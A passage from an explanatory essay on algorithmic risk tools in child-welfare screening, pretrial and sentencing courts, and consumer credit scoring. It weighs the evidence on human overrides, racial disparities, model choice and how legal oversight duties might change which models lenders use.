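Rittenhouse and colleagues asked instead whether the racial gap in investigations shrank when screeners got the tool. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which the screener could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points.

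| Who decides | Racial gap in investigations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| The score alone | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

The two studies cover different years and count cases differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the studies don't contradict each other. Screeners who had the score produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have, and apparently a smaller one than they had produced without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly call the score-alone comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. It is still the right comparison for deciding whether the people matter.

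Most of the improvement came from the default. Among reports with the highest scores, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%. The overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half, although that estimate is statistically weaker.

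A smaller gap could also mean that screeners were ignoring Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at reports that screeners had closed but that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Part of the narrowing seems to have come from investigating more white families with high scores. Investigations that were not followed by a removal also increased among high-scoring families of both groups. Whether that increase was harmful depends on whether the investigations brought those families help or only frightened them.

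Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county, as they disclose. The method also compares one period with another, so some other change in the county could explain part of the result. The researchers partly address this by using abuse reports, which the tool can't affect, as a control group for removals.

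An earlier independent evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), was less encouraging. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action afterwards, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and decisions to close became slightly less accurate. The evaluation found no large or consistent differences between racial groups.

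### Choices that a screener cannot override

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues audited the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a project of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They argue that the county was making policy when it made seemingly technical choices, such as which records to use, how to turn probabilities into scores, and whether to score a child or a household.

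The household score shows only the highest score among a family's children, so larger families tend to score higher. About 15% of children fall into the top three of the 20 bands. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching those bands, and a family with four children would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴). Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real difference is much smaller but in the same direction. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports involving Black children tend to list more children. Showing only the highest score therefore tends to raise those families' scores, even though race is not an input.

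Another choice is how long a record counts. HRDAG (2023) says some predictors cast permanent suspicion on a family, and that both the civil-liberties group and the US Department of Justice worried about the effect on parents with disabilities. A parent cannot undo a past jail stay or diagnosis. A screener who disregards the score in one case still cannot stop the tool from counting the same fact the next time somebody calls.

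Screeners may not even know these choices exist. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which call screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked. Families know even less, because the county does not tell them their scores. Hotline staff therefore review how the county applies the score to one family, but not the cut-off of 18 or the list of inputs.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

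The strongest evidence that a score can help comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The tool, which resembles Allegheny's, is a lasso regression that predicts a child's removal from home within two years and gives scores from 1 to 20. Its developers chose lasso over tree ensembles because it ran faster. The county does not use the score to set a default decision. A team of about five social workers discusses each report, may look up the score, and has to agree on what to do.

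The software randomly assigned each household to have its score shown to the team or hidden. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a child kept the same assignment if somebody reported the family again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the tool's developers controlled. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, or about one fewer admission for every 29 children. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the finding is promising but not firm. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, from emergencies to substance exposure, improved slightly, and the improvement just met the usual standard of statistical significance.

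The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. They also had not planned to test the share of children with extremely high values on the index, which fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. But all six components moved in the right direction. In the 11% of cases where a team tried to open the score but a technical problem prevented it, the children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

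The findings on race are much weaker. In the control group, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in that comparison had as few as 23. Health gaps also seemed to narrow, though not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier draft reported the narrowing as highly significant because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

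The teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often, and the total number of investigations did not rise. Discussion notes suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, and that they paid more attention to recent changes. Because the score predicts only how much danger a child is in, the team still has to judge how much a visit would help. A family with a long record, for example, might have been investigated last month, and another visit might achieve little.

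Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. They inferred this from the data because the law did not let them leave decisions to software. Managers had trained the teams with examples of when not to follow the score, such as a first report of sexual abuse about a family with no history. The trial belongs to a research programme led by the tool's developers, but its use of hospital data makes it harder to dismiss than a study that relies on the agency's own decisions. A similar trial at another agency, which the pandemic disrupted, was too small to detect effects on children's health.

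### Kept in Pittsburgh, dropped in Oregon

In October 2026, Allegheny County's web page still described the AFST as in use. Allegheny County DHS (2024) reports that Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were also using decision aids by 2024. The federal government has also become more favourable to such tools. The think tank FREOPP cites a 2026 brief from the Administration for Children and Families on the opportunities for predictive models in child welfare.

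NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes many child removals, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple in the Pittsburgh area. The couple allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities, and their lawyers say the AFST played a part, though all the defendants are people.

Oregon stopped using its own tool in 2022. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this to concerns that it might affect Black families disproportionately. The state announced the decision a few weeks after the Associated Press investigation of the AFST, the tool that had inspired Oregon's. California's social services department had already abandoned plans for a similar model, partly because of the same concern.

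Oregon replaced its earlier tool with Structured Decision Making, a set of questions that workers answer by hand to reach a recommendation. Allegheny County DHS says about two-thirds of states use some version of it. A law limited to AI would probably have covered the tool Oregon dropped but not its replacement, though both help decide whether an investigator visits a family. The replacement's racial effects deserve the same scrutiny, since having a person answer the questions does not necessarily make those effects smaller.

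### Kentucky judges and a recommendation

Kentucky offers an unusually clean test of a recommendation's effect, because the state introduced one without changing its score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points table that Kentucky courts used from March 2011. The table has 12 questions and a maximum of 24 points. Scores up to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the category but not the number.

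In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), past misdemeanours (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which brings a recommendation of release without money bail. If the defendant also can't show a means of support, the score is 14 and there is no recommendation.

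In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a law that recommended release without money bail for defendants scored as low or moderate risk. Just before the law, 90% of cases fell into those categories, but judges let only 32% of those defendants go without money bail. Such lenient decisions rose by about 50% after the law took effect. Not all of that increase came from the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

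Judges seem to have changed their behaviour even where the score gave them no new information. Among people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Any judge could already see that these defendants were low risk. Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, who could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Jailing someone who would have come back to court has no consequences for the judge, because nobody ever learns of the mistake.

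Judges still rejected the recommendation very often. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The release rate rose less than the rate of lenient decisions, probably because some defendants could already afford bail and would have gone free either way.

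Judges also overrode the recommendation unevenly by race. Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges were lenient about equally often with Black and white defendants whose risk was low or moderate. Afterwards, there was a gap of 10 points. Across all defendants, the racial gap was 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants scored as high risk.

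Cheng and colleagues found the reverse in Pittsburgh, where people narrowed the gap that the score would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the Kentucky research, give two reasons for the difference between defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendation more often, and among defendants with low or moderate scores, judges overruled it more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A right to override can therefore reduce a disparity or create one, and nobody can tell from the text of the law which it will do.

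### Mercy, indifference and one judge in Wisconsin

In Virginia, judges who sentence people for certain non-violent felonies see a score used to identify low-risk offenders as candidates for alternatives to prison. In research published in 2024, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to lengthen sentences for people with high scores and shorten them for people with low ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

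One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because the young are less to blame. Following the score in every case would mainly have sent more young people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state, although sentences for Black defendants rose in relative terms in the courts that appeared to use the score most.

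These overrides look like errors if the only aim is to predict crime, but not necessarily if a sentence should also reflect how much punishment someone deserves. An auditor who counted every departure from the score as a mistake would be treating prediction as the judges' only goal, when the law also gives them others.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing instrument introduced there in 2020. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several studies in which court officials had mixed opinions of pretrial scores and some used them far more than others. A score that everyone ignores does little harm, but it also does no good, and the court still pays for it.

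Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a random selection of cases, and only the usual information in the rest. Their first results, published in 2023 and based on about 1,900 cases, showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did next. There were signs that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but no sign that it changed racial disparities.

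Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later analyzed whether the judge made better decisions with the PSA. They counted a demand for cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The PSA's recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen the PSA, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones.

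That is a limited point in favour of keeping a person in charge. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might have followed the PSA more closely, or had worse judgement for it to correct. And if the tool makes no difference to decisions, the county still needs a reason to pay for producing the scores.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies prescribing human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green objects that all of them assume abilities that people mostly lack. In the experiments he reviews, people are poor at judging how reliable a prediction is, and often override good predictions and accept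 bad ones.

Green therefore argues that oversight requirements can do harm. They let an agency adopt a doubtful tool on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes. When the official doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little control over the tool and perhaps a few minutes for each case. Green would instead require the agency, before using the tool, to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the agency's particular form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

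The Pittsburgh screeners are the best counterexample to the first part of this argument. They made sound decisions about many families whose scores were too low, even though nobody had told them that anything was wrong. Colorado's teams got better results with a score than without one and didn't follow it mechanically. So people can exercise useful oversight, but both groups had access to the original records, and those in Colorado also had colleagues to argue with and training in when to disregard the score. An official who has 400 files a day and sees only the score has none of these advantages.

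The evidence supports Green's second point better than the first. Kentucky's judges had full discretion, and the way they used it created a racial gap among low- and moderate-risk defendants that had not existed before. Allegheny's screeners worked for months with a fault in the tool that they could partly work around but not fix. In both cases, the tool still needed testing and people's use of it still needed monitoring, even though capable people were involved.

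A legislator who wants duties to depend on autonomy would do better to ask what happens if the person who signs the decision does nothing, since the signature alone reveals little. In Allegheny County, a family with a score of 19 is investigated unless a screener persuades a supervisor otherwise, while in Colorado the score has no consequence until the team agrees on one. The legislator would also need to know what information the person has apart from the score, and who takes the blame if an override goes wrong.

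An agency cannot study how its staff use a tool before they have it, but it can gather the evidence Green requires by introducing the tool for some cases and withholding it for others, as Colorado and Dane County did. A regulator could also learn from this what officials would have decided on their own, which agreement rates cannot show. In Colorado, the teams' decisions were no more closely tied to the scores after the teams could see them, and a regulator who checked only that would have concluded that the tool had no influence. However, such a trial needs a great many cases. Even with 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills could not tell whether the tool changed how many of them were removed from home.

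## What changes when a lender replaces a regression with machine learning?

If the choice of technique matters anywhere, it should matter in consumer lending. Software often refuses applications without human review, so nobody can make up for a bad score as a call screener or a judge sometimes can. Large lenders also have millions of past loans from which a flexible model can learn.

### From a scorecard to a tree ensemble

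A credit scorecard is a points table with two refinements, and its points usually come from a logistic regression. The lender sorts each fact into bands, so that less than a year in the current job might earn 10 points, one to five years 25, and anything longer 40. A fact's effect can then level off or reverse, which a single weight would not allow. The lender also scales the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 600, and every 20 points doubles those odds. The risk of default is then 1 in 31 (3.2%) at 600 and 1 in 61 (1.6%) at 620.

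Tree ensembles add interactions, which a scorecard normally leaves out, so the effect of one fact about a borrower can depend on another. A single decision tree splits past borrowers by whichever question best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, then splits each group by another question. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each built on a random sample of the loans. Boosting, which programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost use, builds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

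### How much accuracy a lender gains

In older comparisons on credit data, some flexible models predicted modestly better than logistic regression, but others did not. In 2015, researchers ranked 41 methods on eight sets of loan records. Logistic regression came 16th and a random forest 12th, while combinations of several different kinds of model took the first 11 places. Some of the most elaborate methods, which choose a different combination of models for each applicant, did worse than logistic regression. In a 2021 comparison on ten sets of loans, XGBoost had the best average rank, but its lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant. Ordinary neural networks got worse as the researchers added layers. A regulator who judged by sophistication which of these models predicted best would often have been wrong.

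The newest large comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, shows a wider gap. It covers 33 methods and 14 sets of loans. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.715, which was 3.5 points below CatBoost and 4.9 points below TabPFN-3, which beat it on all 14 sets. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developers trained in advance, largely on artificial tables. A lender gives it old loans together with new applications and receives predictions straight away, without the usual step of fitting the model to its own loans. In Kentucky's criminal records, less than one point separated the best readable models from XGBoost, so the near-parity in predicting reoffending does not carry over fully to lending.

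The gap may be smaller in a working bank, because the regression in this comparison mostly gave each number a single weight, whereas a real scorecard would split the number into bands. The researchers also used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the loans, fits the model to the rest and tests it on those set aside. This works well for comparing models on similar borrowers, but it doesn't test whether a flexible model would keep its lead after a recession.

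A better ranking can save a lender a lot of money. In the 2015 comparison, replacing logistic regression with a random forest reduced the estimated cost of wrong decisions by 5.7%, averaged over a range of assumptions about how much more a bad loan costs than a wrongly refused one. At that rate, a lender that loses €100 million a year to such mistakes would save €5.7 million a year.

The flexible models did worse at predicting the overall default rate. TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost tended to overestimate it, by 1.27 points on average, although the direction varied. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points, because the standard way of fitting it makes its average prediction equal the actual default rate in the data used to fit it.

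If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, a model that overestimates risk will lead it to reject people it meant to accept. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes and adjusting the predictions to match. This is routine, but someone has to notice that the model needs it.

### A random forest and 9.4 million American mortgages

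The best evidence for the technique view comes from *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020), which changed the model but kept the borrowers and the purpose of the score the same. The study linked mortgage applications, which record race and income, to repayment data for 9.4 million loans from 2009 to 2013. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years, which fewer than 1% did. Fuster and colleagues fitted a plain logistic regression, a regression with bands for income, credit score and loan size relative to the value of the house, and a random forest. They used 70% of the loans for fitting and the rest for testing.

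The plain regression had an AUC of 0.852, the banded regression 0.857 and the forest 0.863. About two-fifths of the improvement came from adding bands, which any analyst can do within a GLM. None of the three predicted individual defaults well, and even the forest explained only about 3% of the variation in who defaulted.

A small gain in accuracy can still change many people's risk estimates. Suppose a regression puts 1,000 borrowers at a 2% risk, and a more flexible model separates them into 500 at 1% and 500 at 3%. The average is still 2%, but every borrower's estimate has changed. If 60% of the Black borrowers and only 45% of the white borrowers fall into the 3% group, the new model widens the racial gap in estimated risk without using race as an input.

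This is roughly what happened with the mortgages. According to Fuster and colleagues, the forest gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower estimated risk than the regression did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders compete on price and use each model's estimates to set interest rates.

| Borrowers | Accepted, regression | Accepted, forest | Interest rate against the average, regression | Interest rate against the average, forest |
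|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 points | +0.060 points |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 points | −0.008 points |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 points | −0.090 points |
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 points | −0.123 points |

The random forest accepted slightly more people in every group, with the largest increase for Black borrowers. But it also raised Black borrowers' average rate by 0.038 percentage points, or about $76 a year on a $200,000 loan. The gap between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers' average rates grew from 0.105 to 0.150 points. Rates also varied more within each group, so some Black borrowers got much lower rates, while others had increases larger than the average.

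Most of the forest's improvement came from its flexibility, not from working out who was Black from the other facts. Fuster and colleagues tested this by adding race to the banded regression, which produced less than 8% of the improvement they got from switching to the forest without race. A ban on inputs that stand in for race would therefore probably leave most of the change in place.

These results support the technique view, since changing only the model changed what different groups would pay. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, Fuster and colleagues again concluded that Black and Hispanic borrowers are disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. It is less clear whether the borrowers who lost were wronged, because if the forest's estimates are more accurate, some of them had been paying less than their risk would justify.

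But most of the inequality was already there under the regression. The acceptance rate for Black borrowers was 12.6 percentage points lower than for white non-Hispanic borrowers under the regression, and 11.8 points lower under the forest. The regression also accounts for 0.105 of the 0.150 points in the interest rate gap. A law that exempted the regression would therefore leave most of this inequality alone.

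The market is also simulated, and everyone in the data had obtained a mortgage. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, a 2025 conference paper, finds much larger racial gaps in credit scores across the population than studies of mortgage borrowers do. The median score was 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. Many people with the lowest scores are therefore probably missing from the mortgage data, and it is uncertain how a random forest would treat them.

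### Thin files

A lender may know very little about an applicant who has had one credit card for a year. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans to investigate how much such thin files contribute to inequality. They began with VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky rejected mortgage applicants were. Those applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether they repaid other debts. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* gives the example of car loans, whose repayment is a good guide to how somebody would handle a mortgage.

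The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. For example, if the AUC were 0.80 for other applicants, it would be about 0.73 or 0.74 for these groups. These errors hurt reliable borrowers most, because a lender that can't tell a safe applicant from a risky one will tend to treat both as average and refuse both if the average is too risky.

Blattner and Nelson distinguish three possible causes. The model may miss patterns in the data, which a better model could capture. The data may be too sparse, in which case no model can supply the missing information. Or some people's futures may be harder to predict, for example because they work in jobs that disappear in a recession.

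Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model caused the accuracy gap by training separate models for each group and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. They tried this with logistic regressions and with advanced machine learning, using hundreds of facts from credit reports. Neither change reduced the gap by much. Differences in credit files, such as the number of loans, the length of the record, and past defaults, explained about half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and adding data on payday loans did not explain it. Blattner and Nelson attribute this remainder to real differences in how predictable people's finances are.

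They also estimate that disparities in mortgage approval would shrink by up to half if the scores were equally precise for everyone. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted by their own commercial standards. These estimates depend on a detailed model of how lenders decide, so they are less certain than the measured gap in accuracy. Thin files also tend to stay thin, because someone who is refused a loan today has no repayment record to show next year.

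This is consistent with the mortgage results, because the two studies measured different things. Fuster and colleagues measured whose estimated risk rises when the model changes, while Blattner and Nelson measured how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group. A new model can raise one person's price and lower another's without making much better predictions about people for whom it has little information. A duty to examine the data is likely to help people with thin credit files more than a duty that depends on the model would.

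Machine learning might help borrowers with few records if it allowed lenders to use other sources, such as mobile phone records. Using phone records raises privacy questions whichever technique the lender chooses. TabPFN-3 also has an advantage with small datasets. With only 750 past loans, its AUC was 0.700, against 0.673 for logistic regression. That helps a lender that has had few borrowers, but it doesn't make up for the records an individual borrower lacks.

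### What else a lender has to check

Even if a flexible model predicts better than a short regression, it creates extra work for the lender. US credit law requires lenders to explain refusals, and a flexible model's refusal may have more than one plausible explanation.

Suppose the invented online lender replaces its regression with a tree ensemble and still refuses anyone above a 20% risk. An applicant with a clean file has a 5% risk. A missed payment always adds 10 points. Having both a short time in the current job and high debts adds 16 points, but having only one of them adds nothing. An applicant with all three has a risk of 31%, so the lender refuses her.

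A popular method called SHAP divides the 26 extra points among the three facts. It averages what each fact adds to the risk over every order in which the three could be added to a clean file. The missed payment gets 10 points. The short job adds 16 points in the half of the orders where the debts come before it and nothing in the rest, so it gets 8, and the debts get 8 for the same reason. Another method removes one fact at a time from the real file. Removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 10 points, while removing only the short job or only the debts lowers it by 16.

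| Fact | Share under SHAP | Fall in risk if removed | Risk without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 10 points | 10 points | 21% | Still refused |
| Short time in job | 8 points | 16 points | 15% | Accepted |
| High debts | 8 points | 16 points | 15% | Accepted |

Both calculations are correct, but they rank the reasons in opposite orders. If the lender uses SHAP and tells her that the missed payment was the main reason, she might wait years for it to drop off her record and then be refused again, when paying down her debts would have got her the loan. In a regression without interactions, both methods return each fact's weight, provided the lender measures effects on the score before converting it into a probability. The methods disagree here because of the interaction, and interactions account for much of the ensemble's greater accuracy.

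Equally accurate models can also produce different decisions for the same person. If two models each misclassify 100 of 1,000 applicants, their decisions match for everyone when they get the same 100 people wrong, but differ for 200 people when their errors don't overlap. Because a random forest uses random samples, retraining it on the same loans can move an applicant near the cut-off to the other side. A logistic regression with the same data and inputs gives the same weights every time. Two analysts may still get different regressions because they choose different bands or inputs, but at least they make those choices deliberately.

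In the credit benchmark, CatBoost's predicted default rate was on average about 2.7 percentage points higher than TabPFN-3's on the same loans. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* reports a 43% probability that the two models were practically equivalent at ranking borrowers. A lender might regard them as nearly interchangeable, but with the same cut-off and no recalibration, it would probably refuse more people with CatBoost.

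Models can also go wrong outside the range of their data. Suppose a lender's past borrowers had debts of at most 60% of their income, and a new applicant has debts of 120%. A tree ensemble usually treats her like the most indebted past borrowers, and a scorecard with a top band of "over 50%" would do the same. A regression that adds 0.02 to the score for each percentage point would add 1.2 more than for a borrower at 60%, which multiplies the odds of default by 3.3. The data can't show which answer is better, but a reader can predict the regression's answer from its weight, whereas a neural network might give almost any answer.

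Fuster and colleagues had a related problem when they simulated the mortgage market. They needed to know how likely each borrower was to default at interest rates the borrower had never paid. But lenders had charged riskier people more, so a high rate in the data was partly a sign of risk, not just a cause of it. The estimated effect of the rate on default was about 1.7 times the causal effect found in other research, so they scaled it down. A regression fitted to the same loans can also overstate the effect, and reading its weights would not reveal the error because the weight on the interest rate would look reasonable.

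Additional tests for flexible models therefore seem justified. A lender should check whether its explanations lead people to the right remedy, how many decisions change when it refits the model, and how the model treats applicants unlike most of those in the data. The ordinary checks on a regression are still necessary.

### How duties change the choice of model

The duties could affect which model a lender uses. Let G be a lender's yearly gain from switching from a regression to a flexible model, after software and staff costs, and let K be the yearly cost of the full legal duties.

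Suppose a lender would gain G from replacing its regression with machine learning, before paying K to comply with oversight duties. If the duties apply only to complex models, the lender switches when G is greater than K. If they apply to every credit model, the lender pays K either way, so it switches whenever G is positive. Legislators could also impose a base duty on every model and an extra duty, costing Kc, on complex ones. The lender would then switch when G is greater than Kc, because it pays for the base duty either way.

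Suppose meeting the full duties costs €400,000 a year, including €150,000 for tests that only a flexible model needs. The table uses the 5.7% saving from the 2015 comparison as the gain and ignores the cost of software and staff.

| Yearly cost of the lender's wrong decisions | Gain from switching (G) | Only complex models pay €400,000 | Every model pays €400,000 | Every model pays €250,000, complex ones €150,000 more |
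|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €57,000 | Keeps the regression | Switches | Keeps the regression |
| €5 million | €285,000 | Keeps the regression | Switches | Switches |
| €100 million | €5.7 million | Switches | Switches | Switches |

The largest lender switches to machine learning under every rule. If compliance costs are mostly fixed, exempting regressions from oversight has the least influence on the lenders that score the most people.

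Which outcome is better depends on how the models affect applicants, because G measures only the lender's gain. A high hurdle for complex models makes sense if regressions do very little harm and flexible models do harm that testing can't remove. The mortgage data don't fit that case, since most of the racial gap existed under the regression. The rule would also leave the €5 million lender with a regression that nobody has to check, instead of a better model that would have been worth the extra tests.

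Equal duties make sense if both kinds of model need the same tests, or if flexible models benefit applicants in ways that don't increase the lender's profit. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation, the forest accepted 16 more of every 1,000 Black applicants than the regression did. Those applicants would lose their loans if stricter duties for flexible models kept lenders on the regression. But equal duties would make the smallest lender pay €150,000 for tests that a short regression doesn't need. It might even stop using a formula and go back to loan officers' judgement, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

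The evidence from lending suggests that the two techniques share most of their problems and that flexible models add a few of their own. The tiered rule does best in that case, but it works only if Kc is close to the real cost of the extra tests. If Kc is set much too high, the rule in effect exempts regressions.

### Two opposite predictions and an argument for readable models

The German Association of Actuaries warned that equal duties would push firms towards complex models, and the warning has some basis. A law that burdens only complex models sets a hurdle of K for switching to one. Equal duties lower that hurdle to zero, so lenders like the middle one in the table would switch.

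But the hurdle would also be zero with no law at all. Equal duties give neither kind of model an advantage, so a firm whose regression predicts just as well still has no reason to replace it. The actuaries also say that complex models regularly discriminate more, and the mortgage results give that some support. However, their statement is about insurers and contains no data on how firms choose models. A tiered rule would address their concern without exempting anyone.

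John D. Cook, a statistics consultant, predicted in 2023 that companies would instead start avoiding AI to avoid regulation, and might even advertise their products as AI-free. He repeated the point in *Using classical statistics to avoid regulatory burden* after the 2023 US executive order attached reporting duties to its compute threshold. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Cook's prediction is compatible with the actuaries' warning because he has in mind a law that burdens only AI, while they have in mind one that burdens everything.

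The order was a poor example for a lender, though, because a tree ensemble for credit scoring falls far below that threshold. Cook also describes replacing a client's complicated models with a logistic regression that predicted biological outcomes better. G was negative in that case, and the client should have made the change whatever the law required. Cook sells this service, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, but he may still be right.

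An exemption could also lead lenders to change the form of a model more than its substance. A lender could train a tree ensemble, find its 300 most useful interactions and add them to a logistic regression. The result would still be a GLM, but hardly anyone could understand it. Researchers do something similar for convenience. In the 2026 credit benchmark, they first compressed any set of loans with more than 99 inputs, including one with 2,986, into at most 99 blended variables. An applicant could learn almost nothing from the weight on such a blend about why the lender refused her.

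Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case for interpretable models avoids this loophole because she judges a model by whether people can understand it, whatever its type. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards. An explanation that always matched the black box would be the same model, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, and notes that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

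The incentive model also needs a term for secrecy. If a vendor earns S by keeping its formula hidden, it will choose a complex model when G + S exceeds the extra duties, even if G is zero. In that case, customers would pay for opacity without getting better predictions. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. Her milder proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would be particularly useful in lending, because a regulator could see how much accuracy the complex model adds.

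Credit is one of the harder cases for her view that readable models lose little accuracy, because CatBoost beat plain logistic regression by 3.5 points of AUC. But other readable models can do better than plain logistic regression. Bands closed about two-fifths of the gap in the mortgage data, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* cites several studies in which readable models, including generalised additive models, often gave up little accuracy.

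There is very little direct evidence on how legal duties change lenders' choice of models. The actuaries argue from principle, Cook offers a forecast and one client's experience, and the euro figures in the table are invented apart from the 5.7%. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to credit scoring, so it is too early to know how European lenders will respond to them. Supervisors could record now which models lenders use, how accurate they are and what they cost to check, and collect the same information again a few years later. Without the earlier record, it would be hard to tell whether lenders had changed models because of the law or because the new models were better.

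## Can rules that follow the decision be made to work?

Critics expect stakes-based rules to fail, either by covering every spreadsheet that touches an important decision or by allowing so many exceptions that anyone can avoid the rules. The United States and Canada already have several stakes-based rules, and the oldest has applied to lenders' points tables since the 1970s.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

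The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. When someone applies for credit, the lender has the same basic duties whether it uses a neural network, a scorecard or a branch manager's instinct, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. The law also gives lenders little reason to replace a scorecard with a manager's instinct, because the duties would still apply.

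Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, treats statistical scores differently in one respect. A scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions. Its developer must have built it from data on good and bad borrowers who applied within a reasonable recent period, designed it to assess creditworthiness for legitimate business purposes, and validated it by accepted statistical methods. It must also be revalidated periodically and adjusted if its predictions get worse. Every other way of judging applicants is "judgmental", including a points table that a manager wrote from experience.

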